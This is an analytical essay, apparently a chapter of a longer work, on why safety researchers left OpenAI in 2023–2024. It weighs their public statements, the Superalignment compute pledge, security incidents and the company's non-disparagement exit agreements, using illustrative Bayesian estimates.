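These are recollections, and they make his later disappointment look larger. His writing at the time was more mixed. In online comments in spring 2023, about a year before he resigned, he put the probability of catastrophe at around 80%. He thought many of his colleagues were mistaken about how suddenly AI would advance, and he complained that AI labs were neglecting basic safety measures because they were racing and didn't take the problem seriously. But he was also working on tests for dangerous capabilities,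 and he was tentatively optimistic about the plan behind them, in which society would agree not to build systems that were too dangerous until alignment and security research had caught up. So he did have some hope in 2023, though "substantial" may overstate it.

### From a talk with Altman to resignation

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more time and money into guarding against AI's risks instead of rushing to improve its models. According to Kokotajlo, Altman said he agreed, but little changed. The Times does not report whether they spoke before or after the board crisis.

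Kokotajlo was already thinking about leaving before that crisis. In August 2024 he told the journalist Sharon Goldman that the crisis had "sort of sealed the deal" and that there had been "no turning back after that". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) leaves it unclear whether he meant his own decision or the company's direction. He regretted not leaving sooner but did not regret joining.

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. In an email to his team, he wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, and that people at the company were rushing forward and rationalising what they did. In May he told Vox, as quoted by The Decoder, that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". By 4 June he was helping to organise a group of nine current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness and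 secrecy. They published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously and to stop using agreements that prevented criticism.

### What he saw and what anyone could read

Several of Kokotajlo's reasons rest on things outsiders could not observe. One is his talk with Altman, which is weak evidence by itself because a chief executive might say he agreed with a worried researcher just to be polite, and because only Kokotajlo has described the conversation. The lack of change afterwards matters more, and a researcher was well placed to notice it.

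Kokotajlo also said the Deployment Safety Board rarely seemed to slow anything down. That could mean the reviews were weak, or that the models OpenAI submitted were safe enough to pass. The Indian test of GPT-4 supports the first explanation, but he had only heard about it from others. Microsoft initially denied that the test had used GPT-4 but later withdrew the denial, so his secondhand account was more accurate on that point than the company's first statement. His claim that the safety board learned of the test and did nothing to stop a wider release has not been similarly confirmed.

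Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing came from his own work. He had written scenarios of how the next few years of AI might go, and OpenAI kept them for internal use. He told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Outsiders saw only the papers that came out and could not tell how many others there were.

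Other reasons were public. Newspapers reported in November 2023 that directors who worried about AGI safety had lost their seats and that Altman had returned. Kokotajlo learned this in much the same way as outsiders did, but he treated it as a turning point. This makes sense if he already doubted the management. A board's power to dismiss the chief executive matters most when he might behave badly, so losing those directors was worse news for people who distrusted Altman than for people who thought he needed little supervision. Kokotajlo also said it felt to him as though Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then, but this was an insider's impression, not a specific fact that others can check.

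His belief that AGI was close also rested at least partly on public evidence, as the 2021 comments show. By June 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027. Anything he had seen of unreleased models may have contributed to that estimate, but he could not describe it to outsiders.

The confidentiality agreement Kokotajlo signed when he joined OpenAI still applied after he left. He explained this in May 2024 in a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, adding that he had taken on no further obligations when he resigned. He could therefore call OpenAI irresponsible, but he was not free to publish the internal documents and results that would let others judge whether he was right. He had other reasons for saying little in May. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". A month later he described his talk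 with Altman and the test in India to the Times. He has not said whether his agreement allowed this or he chose to take the risk.

OpenAI responded to the June letter by saying it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said employees could raise concerns in several ways, including through an anonymous integrity hotline. The company gave Goldman nearly the same statement in August. The parts of the two replies quoted in the press did not address what Kokotajlo had said about Altman or the safety board.

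### What the equity shows

Kokotajlo's resignation and his refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement were separate decisions. He later recalled that he received the papers after he had said his goodbyes. They included a promise never to criticise the company, and he understood that unless he signed, he would lose his vested equity, the company units he had already earned as part of his pay. He and his wife talked it over, consulted lawyers and decided to refuse.

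Kokotajlo valued his OpenAI equity at about $1.7 million, according to the Times, while TIME puts it at about $2 million. He estimated that this was about 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked what he meant, he chose "$85 on top of a remaining $15", so the percentage counts the equity as part of the family's wealth. Based on the Times figure, they had about $2 million in total and expected to keep about $300,000.

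Economists call a refusal like Kokotajlo's a costly signal. Anyone can say they distrust a company, so saying it is weak evidence that they do. Someone with no real criticism of the company has much less reason to give up most of their wealth for the freedom to criticise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten departing employees who seriously distrust OpenAI would refuse to sign, compared with one in 200 of those who do not. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.005 = 20 in favour of serious distrust. Signing has a ratio of 0.90/0.995, or about 0.9, so it is almost no evidence of whether a person distrusts the company.

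Kokotajlo didn't lose the money. After the exit terms became public, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a copy of his Wikipedia article, says he confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his. This hardly weakens the signal, which depends on the loss he expected when he refused. Even if he had thought he had a one-in-five chance of keeping the equity, his expected loss would have been about $1.4 million.

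Refusing to sign may also have protected Kokotajlo's career. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably be ruled out of leadership in AI safety, especially in policy. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. But few people would give up most of their savings to stay eligible for nonprofit jobs, so this explains only part of his choice.

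None of this shows that he was right about OpenAI. How much he was willing to give up depended on how strongly he believed that the company was irresponsible, whether or not he had good evidence for that belief. His AGI forecasts show that he could hold a view sincerely and still need to revise it. By November 2025 he had moved his median estimate for AGI from 2027 into the 2030s, and he later moved it back to 2029.

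### Was OpenAI's conduct priced in for him?

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety rules on developers of the most powerful AI models. Kokotajlo told Goldman he was disappointed but not surprised. He and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a letter about the bill that the company's complaints "do not seem in good faith". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* quotes their statement in the letter that they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly".

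Kokotajlo said the opposition was "in some sense" a betrayal of the 2022 plan, under which companies would test their models for long-term risks, commit to responses if the models crossed dangerous thresholds, and let lawmakers use those commitments as a template. Even after he had stopped expecting OpenAI to keep to that plan, he could still want it to and be disappointed when it didn't.

The news of OpenAI's opposition should have changed his mind only a little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a responsible lab had a 50% chance of opposing the bill, since reasonable people disliked its details, and an irresponsible lab had a 95% chance. Someone who thought OpenAI had a 15% chance of being responsible should have lowered that estimate to 8% after OpenAI opposed the bill, but raised it to 64% if OpenAI had supported it. Anthropic supported the bill, with some reservations, so it was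 possible for OpenAI to do the same.

Kokotajlo does not seem to have published a forecast that OpenAI would oppose SB 1047, so the only evidence that he expected it is his own account. The closest thing to an earlier prediction is his April email. He wrote it before OpenAI broke up the team working on superhuman AI, before the public learned of the exit agreements, and before the company opposed the bill. All three events fit what he wrote, but "behave responsibly" is too vague to score, and he was predicting conduct near AGI, which none of those events tested.

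In 2023, Kokotajlo was already sceptical about AI labs in general, but he thought the plan for testing and restraint might work. By August 2024 he thought OpenAI had betrayed that plan. If he had fully expected the company's conduct when he joined, he would have had no reason for even tentative optimism. His 2023 comments are therefore closer to a failed prediction than his reaction to SB 1047, which shows only that he had lost most of his trust by then.

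### How much came from what he believed already

A sceptic can fairly say that Kokotajlo already expected AI to go badly when he joined a company that was building it as fast as possible, and that he left calling the company reckless. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not will call many ordinary business decisions irresponsible. The prominent researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, like LeCun, thought AGI was decades away and might not have been alarmed by what Kokotajlo saw.

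This ought to reduce how much an outsider learns from his departure. Suppose someone with his starting beliefs had a 90% chance of losing confidence in OpenAI if it was irresponsible and a 60% chance if it was responsible. An outsider who was 60% confident that OpenAI was responsible would then be 50% confident after his departure. For an employee who arrived unworried, those chances might be 50% and 5%, and the same departure would lower the outsider's confidence to 13%. Both employees could be equally sincere and give up the same amount of money.

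But he already held those beliefs when he joined OpenAI, so they cannot by themselves explain why he lost trust in the company. He also did not become more pessimistic about AI overall. In June 2024 he put the probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, if anything slightly below his estimate of about 80% the previous spring.

That reply is good but incomplete, because he also came to think there was less time. Conduct that seemed tolerable with AGI perhaps eight years away might seem reckless with three years left, even if OpenAI had not changed. This problem affects his factual claims less, since whether Microsoft skipped a safety review does not depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of doom.

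People who shared his worries also disagreed with him. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had friends who still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and Platformer wrote in June 2024 that most of the company's employees seemed content. Kokotajlo warned those who stayed that the majority view and their own incentives would shape what seemed reasonable to them. His friends could have replied that he, too, came from a community with a majority view.

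## OpenAI's safety teams, from the compute pledge to their dissolution

When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, OpenAI's best-known safety team, Superalignment, was nine months old. It was dissolved about a month later. OpenAI had announced the team on 5 July 2023, with Sutskever and Leike as its leaders. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over those four years. Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips, and researchers need a lot of it to run large AI experiments.

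### What 20% meant

OpenAI did not say how it would calculate the 20%. "Secured to date" seems to fix the amount at a fifth of what the company had in July 2023, however fast it grew afterwards. Outside readers disagreed about whether the phrase also covered computing power that OpenAI expected to receive later. The company set no schedule and did not reserve the compute for the new team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) commits the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", a task to which the company expected "many teams to contribute".

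The amount of compute OpenAI pledged depends heavily on how the pledge is read. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023 and then used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years. A fifth of the original 100 is 20 units, or about 1.3% of the 1,500 used. Someone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of everything would expect 300 units, fifteen times as much.

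Leike presented the company's commitment enthusiastically ten months before he quit. "20% of compute is not a small amount", he wrote in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He was also recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to sound positive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team who had contributed to the announcement, later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had fixed a share in advance because people there recognised that something, such as a new product, would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research. He thought reasonable people could disagree about the right amount of compute, but he objected that OpenAI had made the commitment publicly, used it to recruit people and then not kept it. The commitment was also too unclear for people to tell when OpenAI was breaking it, which made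 it poorly suited to protecting safety research from more urgent work.

### What the team received

The team's members soon had evidence that outsiders lacked. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. One of the six said nobody had ever told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

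Five of the sources said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while the remaining source said the team had struggled from the start. If the shortage began after the crisis, the team may have lost its influence because Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to win arguments about compute, had voted against Altman. A shortage from the start would suggest that managers had never planned to treat the 20% as binding.

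A single refused request is weak evidence, because chips were scarce and even a well-run lab has to refuse many requests. Repeated refusals are stronger evidence when the team had been publicly promised a fifth of the supply. But the six people could report what the team received much more reliably than why managers had refused its requests. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

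According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 put the team's share lower, at around 1–2%, on old hardware. If that is a percentage of the compute secured by July 2023, it is less than the 4% or so that the team would have received in its ten months under an even schedule. It does fit the schedule that Kahn's source had given as an example of how loosely the pledge could be read. In May 2024, strictly speaking, OpenAI still had three years left to keep its promise, but the team had good reason to think it would not, and the company was about to close the team.

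The public heard of the refusals in the week Leike resigned. A person from the team described them to the press within a day or so of his explanation, and OODA Loop summarised that account. Kahn's fuller article followed on 21 May. The public therefore learned of the trouble about ten months late if it began when the team was formed, or six if it began after the board crisis. During that time the pledge still gave outsiders a reason to trust OpenAI more, even though the people it was meant to help were losing trust in the company.

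### Leike and Sutskever leave

Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on Tuesday 14 May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported. That Friday he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He ended by telling the staff "I am counting on you", according to Goldman (2024).

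Outsiders that week had two conflicting statements from the leaders of the same team. Sutskever's was less informative because he would probably have written something similar whether or not he trusted the people he named. He held a very large amount of OpenAI stock, and a departing founder has many reasons to be gracious. Only about six months earlier, he had written a memo accusing Altman of lying, which was still secret.

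But Sutskever may also have known less than Leike about the team's last months. Kahn's sources said that he had no access to its work after November 2023 and didn't direct it, despite reports that he was still leading it remotely. Leike had seen the refusals continue through the winter. He had more to lose by speaking than by leaving quietly. Part of what he said was specific enough for colleagues to contradict, but five of Kahn's sources backed him up.

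Leike's thread doesn't show when he lost confidence. He wrote that the disagreement had gone on for "quite some time", which could mean six months or two years, and he published no dated record of it. Other senior staff must have known about it, since he had been arguing with them.

OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. It described this as integrating their work more deeply into its research. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI had started to break up the team before either leader announced his departure. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach, with "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and safety work alongside capabilities work. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was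 then developing over theories about how to control much stronger ones.

There are serious arguments for Altman and Brockman's research strategy. Many researchers think people learn more about safety from real systems than from speculation about future ones, and a separate team can easily lose touch with the people who build the models. But Leike had also complained about how OpenAI treated a commitment it had already made, which is a separate issue. Someone could prefer Altman and Brockman's strategy and still agree with him about the commitment.

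### The 2023 breach and Aschenbrenner's memo

By then OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner. The Information reported in April 2024 that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the situation and did not establish what the two researchers had allegedly leaked. Most outsiders had only this account for almost two months.

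Aschenbrenner gave his version on the podcast in June, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* sets out the sequence. He had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient", and colleagues and some leaders mostly told him the memo was helpful. After a major security incident at OpenAI a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors, who pressed the company's leaders about security. The leaders were very unhappy with him, and HR gave him a formal warning. By his account, summarised by Zvi in *OpenAI #8*, HR also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

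Several months later, the company accused Aschenbrenner of leaking a document about safety and security measures, which he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. He said this was normal practice at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that OpenAI had published a similar timetable, its four-year goal for solving alignment. The two differ slightly, because a company can aim to solve alignment by 2027 without expecting a dangerous system to arrive that year. He said that before the company dismissed him, one of its lawyers asked about his views on AGI, his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis.

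The public learned more about the incident in July 2024 from a New York Times story, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the whole staff at a meeting in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

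Every employee at that meeting could have known about the theft, but the public didn't learn of it for another 15 months. It was probably the most widely shared of the secrets discussed so far. It isn't especially strong evidence of bad conduct, because the theft was limited and a careful company might have kept it quiet to avoid inviting more attacks. OpenAI's treatment of an employee who then raised the alarm would be more informative to outsiders, but he and OpenAI give different accounts of it.

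Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". Aschenbrenner agreed that the alleged leak came immediately before the dismissal. But he said OpenAI had told him explicitly that the earlier warning about the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. The leak could have triggered the firing in both accounts, but they conflict over whether the memo made the penalty worse. The termination records might settle this, but neither side has published them.

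OpenAI could also argue that it warned Aschenbrenner for going around his managers, not for his opinion of its security. That objection would be ordinary at most companies, but OpenAI's directors were supposed to supervise those managers. If Aschenbrenner's account of the warning is right, employees learned that telling directors about a security problem could hurt their careers, which would help explain why the board heard so much by accident.

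His account deserves some caution because he had lost his job and wanted to defend his reputation. But he turned down nearly $1 million in equity to avoid signing an exit agreement, and he praised many of his former colleagues. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of the claims he had made since leaving. Matt Knight, its head of security, said the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

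### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving. The Washington Post reported two months later that safety staff had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that some had felt pressure to rush so that the company could keep its launch date. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

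A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a milder account, saying that the week had been enough to complete them, but that the timing was tight and the company was rethinking how it did such work. OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In August OpenAI published its results. It rated GPT-4o low on most of the catastrophic risks it tested for and borderline medium on persuasion, and its own rules allowed a release at that level.

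The party is weak evidence, since companies plan celebrations in advance and can cancel them. The mild test results suggest that this model was acceptable to release, but the staff were worried about whether the company would have delayed one that wasn't. The hurried week is a reason to doubt that it would have, but not enough to be sure.

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman promised "rigorous testing" only days after the GPT-4o launch. Employees who had worked through that week could compare the promise with their own experience. Outsiders lacked the information to judge it until July, two months later. This delay was short by OpenAI's standards, mainly because several people agreed to talk to a newspaper anonymously.

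### Brundage, Campbell and the AGI Readiness team

After Superalignment closed, OpenAI still had a small group called AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world could handle much more powerful AI. Miles Brundage led it as a senior adviser to the executives and the board. In October 2024, after six years at OpenAI, he announced that he was leaving and that the company was moving the group's members to other teams.

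In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. By "ready" he meant able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial.

Brundage's answer that OpenAI was not ready startled many outsiders. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called it "jarring" and the clarification "less than reassuring". OpenAI's leaders already expected it, if Brundage was right about them, because he had told executives and directors where he saw gaps. He did not say when he first told them, so it is unknown how much earlier than the public they knew. He distinguished between being ready in 2024 and being on track to be ready in time. A company can honestly say that it isn't prepared for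 a technology that does not exist yet. He left open the harder question of whether OpenAI was on track, which he thought depended on its safety culture, on regulation and on how difficult the technical problems turned out to be. He thought recent additions to the board were a step in the right direction.

Brundage said he left partly because he wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI's review of its employees' research allowed, though he considered some review reasonable and had helped write the rules. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way, and thought he had done much of what he could inside the company. Most of these reasons concern the kind of work he wanted to do, and he still recommended OpenAI as a place to work. The company said it fully supported his decision, according to NBC DFW, and offered to help with his research.

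Obsolete suspected that Brundage was holding something back. OpenAI was trying to become a more conventional for-profit company at the time, and he had worried about its first move in that direction in 2019. The article suggests that a safety researcher who still hoped to improve the company might avoid criticising it for fear of discouraging other careful people from joining. It also quotes a reader who inferred that Brundage had stopped advising OpenAI's leaders because they weren't listening.

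These explanations are possible, but they make his statement almost useless as evidence, because both harsh and kind words about OpenAI would then show that he distrusted it. It seems better to accept what he said clearly, such as that the publishing constraints had become too much for him, and not to treat his departure as a sign that he had lost confidence in the company.

Rosie Campbell, who worked with him, was more openly unhappy. In a farewell message to colleagues, which she also published, she wrote that she had been "unsettled" by some of the changes over the previous year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She could no longer see a place for her kind of work there. In May 2026 she told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products during her time there. The Mendocino Voice reports that the company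 had offered members of her team the chance to find other jobs internally, but that she saw none that would let her continue her work. She said it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done".

Her testimony had legal weight and added detail, but anyone who had read her farewell message 18 months earlier already knew roughly what she thought. Outsiders also learned of the dissolution without any real delay, because Brundage announced it when he left. Some of his projects went to a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI later broke up that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as reported in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

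### How many left, and over what

Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety in 2023, and that about 16 remained. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest.

This is one former employee's count, made four months after he left, and OpenAI has not published figures to compare it with. Superalignment alone still had about 25 members when it closed, so he must have counted fairly narrowly or used a different date. The size of the fall is still plausible. Fortune named eight researchers who had left, and adding Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, William Saunders and Kokotajlo himself makes 14, exactly the difference between his two numbers. The match may be partly luck, since nobody has published the names behind his count.

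Not all 14 should be counted as people who had lost trust in OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder and one of Fortune's eight, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research. He said that a lack of support for this work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Schulman was senior enough to have known about the compute dispute, so his statement is some evidence in the company's favor, though as a co-founder he might have been polite for the same reasons as Sutskever.

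Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 after four years of safety work, had a different concern. He announced his departure about ten weeks later, in late January 2025, writing that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble and said no lab had a solution to alignment. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible could face competitors who cut corners to catch up. This was mostly a judgement about the whole industry, so it should hardly change anyone's view of whether OpenAI was worse than its rivals.

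| Person | Left OpenAI | What the stated reasons were mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | April 2024, dismissed | Disputed; his complaints were about OpenAI's conduct |
| Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI's conduct and priorities |
| Schulman | August 2024 | Other work |
| Brundage | October 2024 | Other work and independence, partly publishing limits |
| Campbell | Late 2024 | The end of her team's work, and changes at OpenAI |
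| Adler | November 2024 | The race between labs |

Where people went next helps check these reasons. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued the same kind of research, which suggests he objected to how OpenAI in particular was treating that research. Someone who objected mainly to the race would have gained little by joining another competitor, and Adler did not join one.

The categories can also overlap or change. In April 2025 Adler and Campbell were among 12 former employees who asked to file a brief in Musk's case against OpenAI's planned restructuring, so both were by then publicly challenging a company decision. Todor Markov, another of the 12, had also been on Fortune's list of departures. He told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

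## The exit agreements that kept former OpenAI staff silent

The exit agreement that Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner refused to sign banned departing employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and also from revealing that the agreement existed. Most of those who left before May 2024 seem to have signed it. Outsiders could see that few former employees complained about OpenAI, but not that a contract might be the reason.

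### How the agreement worked

OpenAI employees often receive most of their pay as equity. Because the company is private, they can sell it only during tender offers, occasional events in which OpenAI lets current and former staff sell to investors. Employees generally assumed that vested equity was theirs, just like salary they had already been paid.

The incorporation documents of the company that holds the equity, dated 10 April 2023, gave OpenAI much more control than that. Anyone who left had to sign a general release, a promise to give up legal claims, within 60 days or lose all their vested equity. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero, and it had complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

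*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, reproduces the main terms of the release. Besides promising not to sue, the employee agreed never to disparage OpenAI and to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". Anyone who disparaged OpenAI or revealed the terms became liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer. Even an employee who told a friend why she couldn't discuss her old job would have broken the agreement.

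In return, OpenAI let employees keep equity they had already earned. The employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told the journalist Kelsey Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to get advice. In two cases Piper examined, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". After another former employee turned down the first version and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that it would exclude him from future tender offers. That would have left him with units he might never be able to sell, while OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity.

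Beth Barnes, who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, signed the agreement when she left OpenAI. She assumed at the time that it couldn't cover true and reasonable criticism, and lawyers later told her it was probably unenforceable. But an unenforceable contract can still keep people quiet if they believe it is binding or can't afford to challenge it in court.

### What Piper's documents showed

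OpenAI had used non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017 and had tied them to equity since 2019. The managers who issued the exit papers and anyone who had read them knew the terms, but former staff could not warn the people still working there. The public therefore learned of the equity threat about five years after it began, a much longer delay than for any of the facts behind the board crisis.

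Piper's first report appeared in Vox on 17 May 2024, a few weeks after Kokotajlo refused to sign. Her sources said it caused an uproar inside the company, so its contents were news to many insiders too.

Altman responded the next day in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said the exit papers should never have contained a provision for cancelling equity and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and took the blame for not finding it sooner.

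On 22 May, Piper published the documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed a separation letter requiring departing staff to sign a release to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Altman had signed the signature page of the incorporation documents three times.

Kwon's signature is stronger evidence of knowledge than Altman's. The letter Kwon signed stated the threat in one plain sentence, so he could hardly have read it without understanding it. Altman signed incorporation documents, which lawyers draft and a busy executive might not read closely, so he may have been telling the truth when he said he didn't know. But if he knew that departing employees were routinely promising never to criticise OpenAI, he had good reason to ask what they were getting in return. When Piper asked how the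 clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress they had caused but did not answer directly.

OpenAI's conduct after it noticed the problem is easier to judge. Exit papers dated 29 April 2024 and signed by Lightcap still contained the clauses. Kwon said the company had discovered the problem only a week or so earlier. Another company account put the discovery in February, which would mean that OpenAI kept using the terms for at least two more months. OpenAI dropped them within days of Piper's first report.

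Todor Markov, then a researcher at OpenAI, discovered the clause in 2024. According to Futurism, Altman denied knowing about it at an all-staff meeting, shortly before Vox published the documents with his signature. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Markov's later declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things too, and that OpenAI had used its charter as "a smoke screen" to attract idealistic employees.

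That is a large update from one episode, and it depends on Altman having known what he signed. Someone who thought he had been careless would lose more trust in his supervision of the company than in his word. OpenAI did not comment directly on what Markov had said about Altman. The judge rejected the former employees' brief because its factual claims did not help her decide the legal questions.

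### What earlier silence was worth

Piper's reports showed that OpenAI had threatened its own employees to prevent criticism. For years, outsiders had found it mildly reassuring that so few former employees criticised the company, and the reports gave them another explanation for that silence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider is 50% confident that OpenAI's conduct is good, and that a departing employee stays silent with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. One employee's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the outsider's confidence to 75%. Three independent silences have a combined ratio of 3³ = 27, which raises it to 96%.

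Now suppose an exit agreement keeps most critics quiet, raising the chance of silence under bad conduct to 0.85. The ratio for each silence falls to 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06. One silence raises the outsider's confidence to about 51%, and three raise it to only 54%.

An outsider who had become 96% confident in the company's good conduct by counting former employees' silences should therefore fall back to 54% on learning of the agreement, before considering whether the agreement is evidence of bad conduct. If a company with good conduct has a 10% chance of using such an agreement and a company with bad conduct has a 40% chance, the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, and the outsider ends up at 23%. More than half of the drop comes from no longer counting the silences as evidence of good conduct.

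People who already suspected a secret agreement had less to take back. Suppose someone had always thought there was a 20% chance of one, whether OpenAI's conduct was good or bad. If one former employee stayed silent, their confidence that the conduct was good would have risen to 69%, compared with 75% for someone without that suspicion. If three stayed silent, it would have risen to 83%, compared with 96%. The suspicion makes more difference when several people stay silent because the same contract could explain all of their silence.

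### William Saunders before and after

William Saunders joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on the alignment team that became Superalignment, eventually managing four people who studied how language models work internally. He resigned on 15 February 2024. In May, before Piper's first report, he posted on the forum LessWrong as William_S, giving a factual summary of his work. When readers asked why he had resigned and why he was announcing it then, he answered, "No comment."

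One reader inferred from this that Saunders had signed an NDA that also barred him from mentioning it. Another reasoned that he would have given his reasons in the first post if he had been willing and able. A third suggested that he and others might have left over ordinary office politics and had nothing interesting to reveal.

The guess about a contract was reasonable, because a person who is free to talk and has no serious complaint can easily say so, while "No comment" predictably makes people suspicious of their former employer. The answer also hinted that Saunders was unhappy with OpenAI, since a happy former employee could have praised the company without breaking a promise not to criticise it. But readers could not tell what he might be unhappy about.

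Later that month, OpenAI promised to release former employees, and within two weeks Saunders signed a public letter criticising AI companies. In August he and Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). On 17 September Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee.

William Saunders told senators that he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

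Outsiders had already heard Aschenbrenner's complaints about OpenAI's security and read about the 2023 hack. Saunders added a more specific claim, which the company could check against its own records. He had known about the weaknesses before he resigned seven months earlier. The exit agreement can explain only about the first three months of the delay, because he could criticise the company publicly by early June.

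Saunders had left OpenAI in February, so his inside knowledge can hardly have changed between "No comment" and the Senate hearing. His freedom to speak had changed, and so had his circumstances, since Leike had complained publicly in the meantime and other former colleagues had also spoken out. Saunders did not say in his testimony whether he had signed an exit agreement, so the readers' explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

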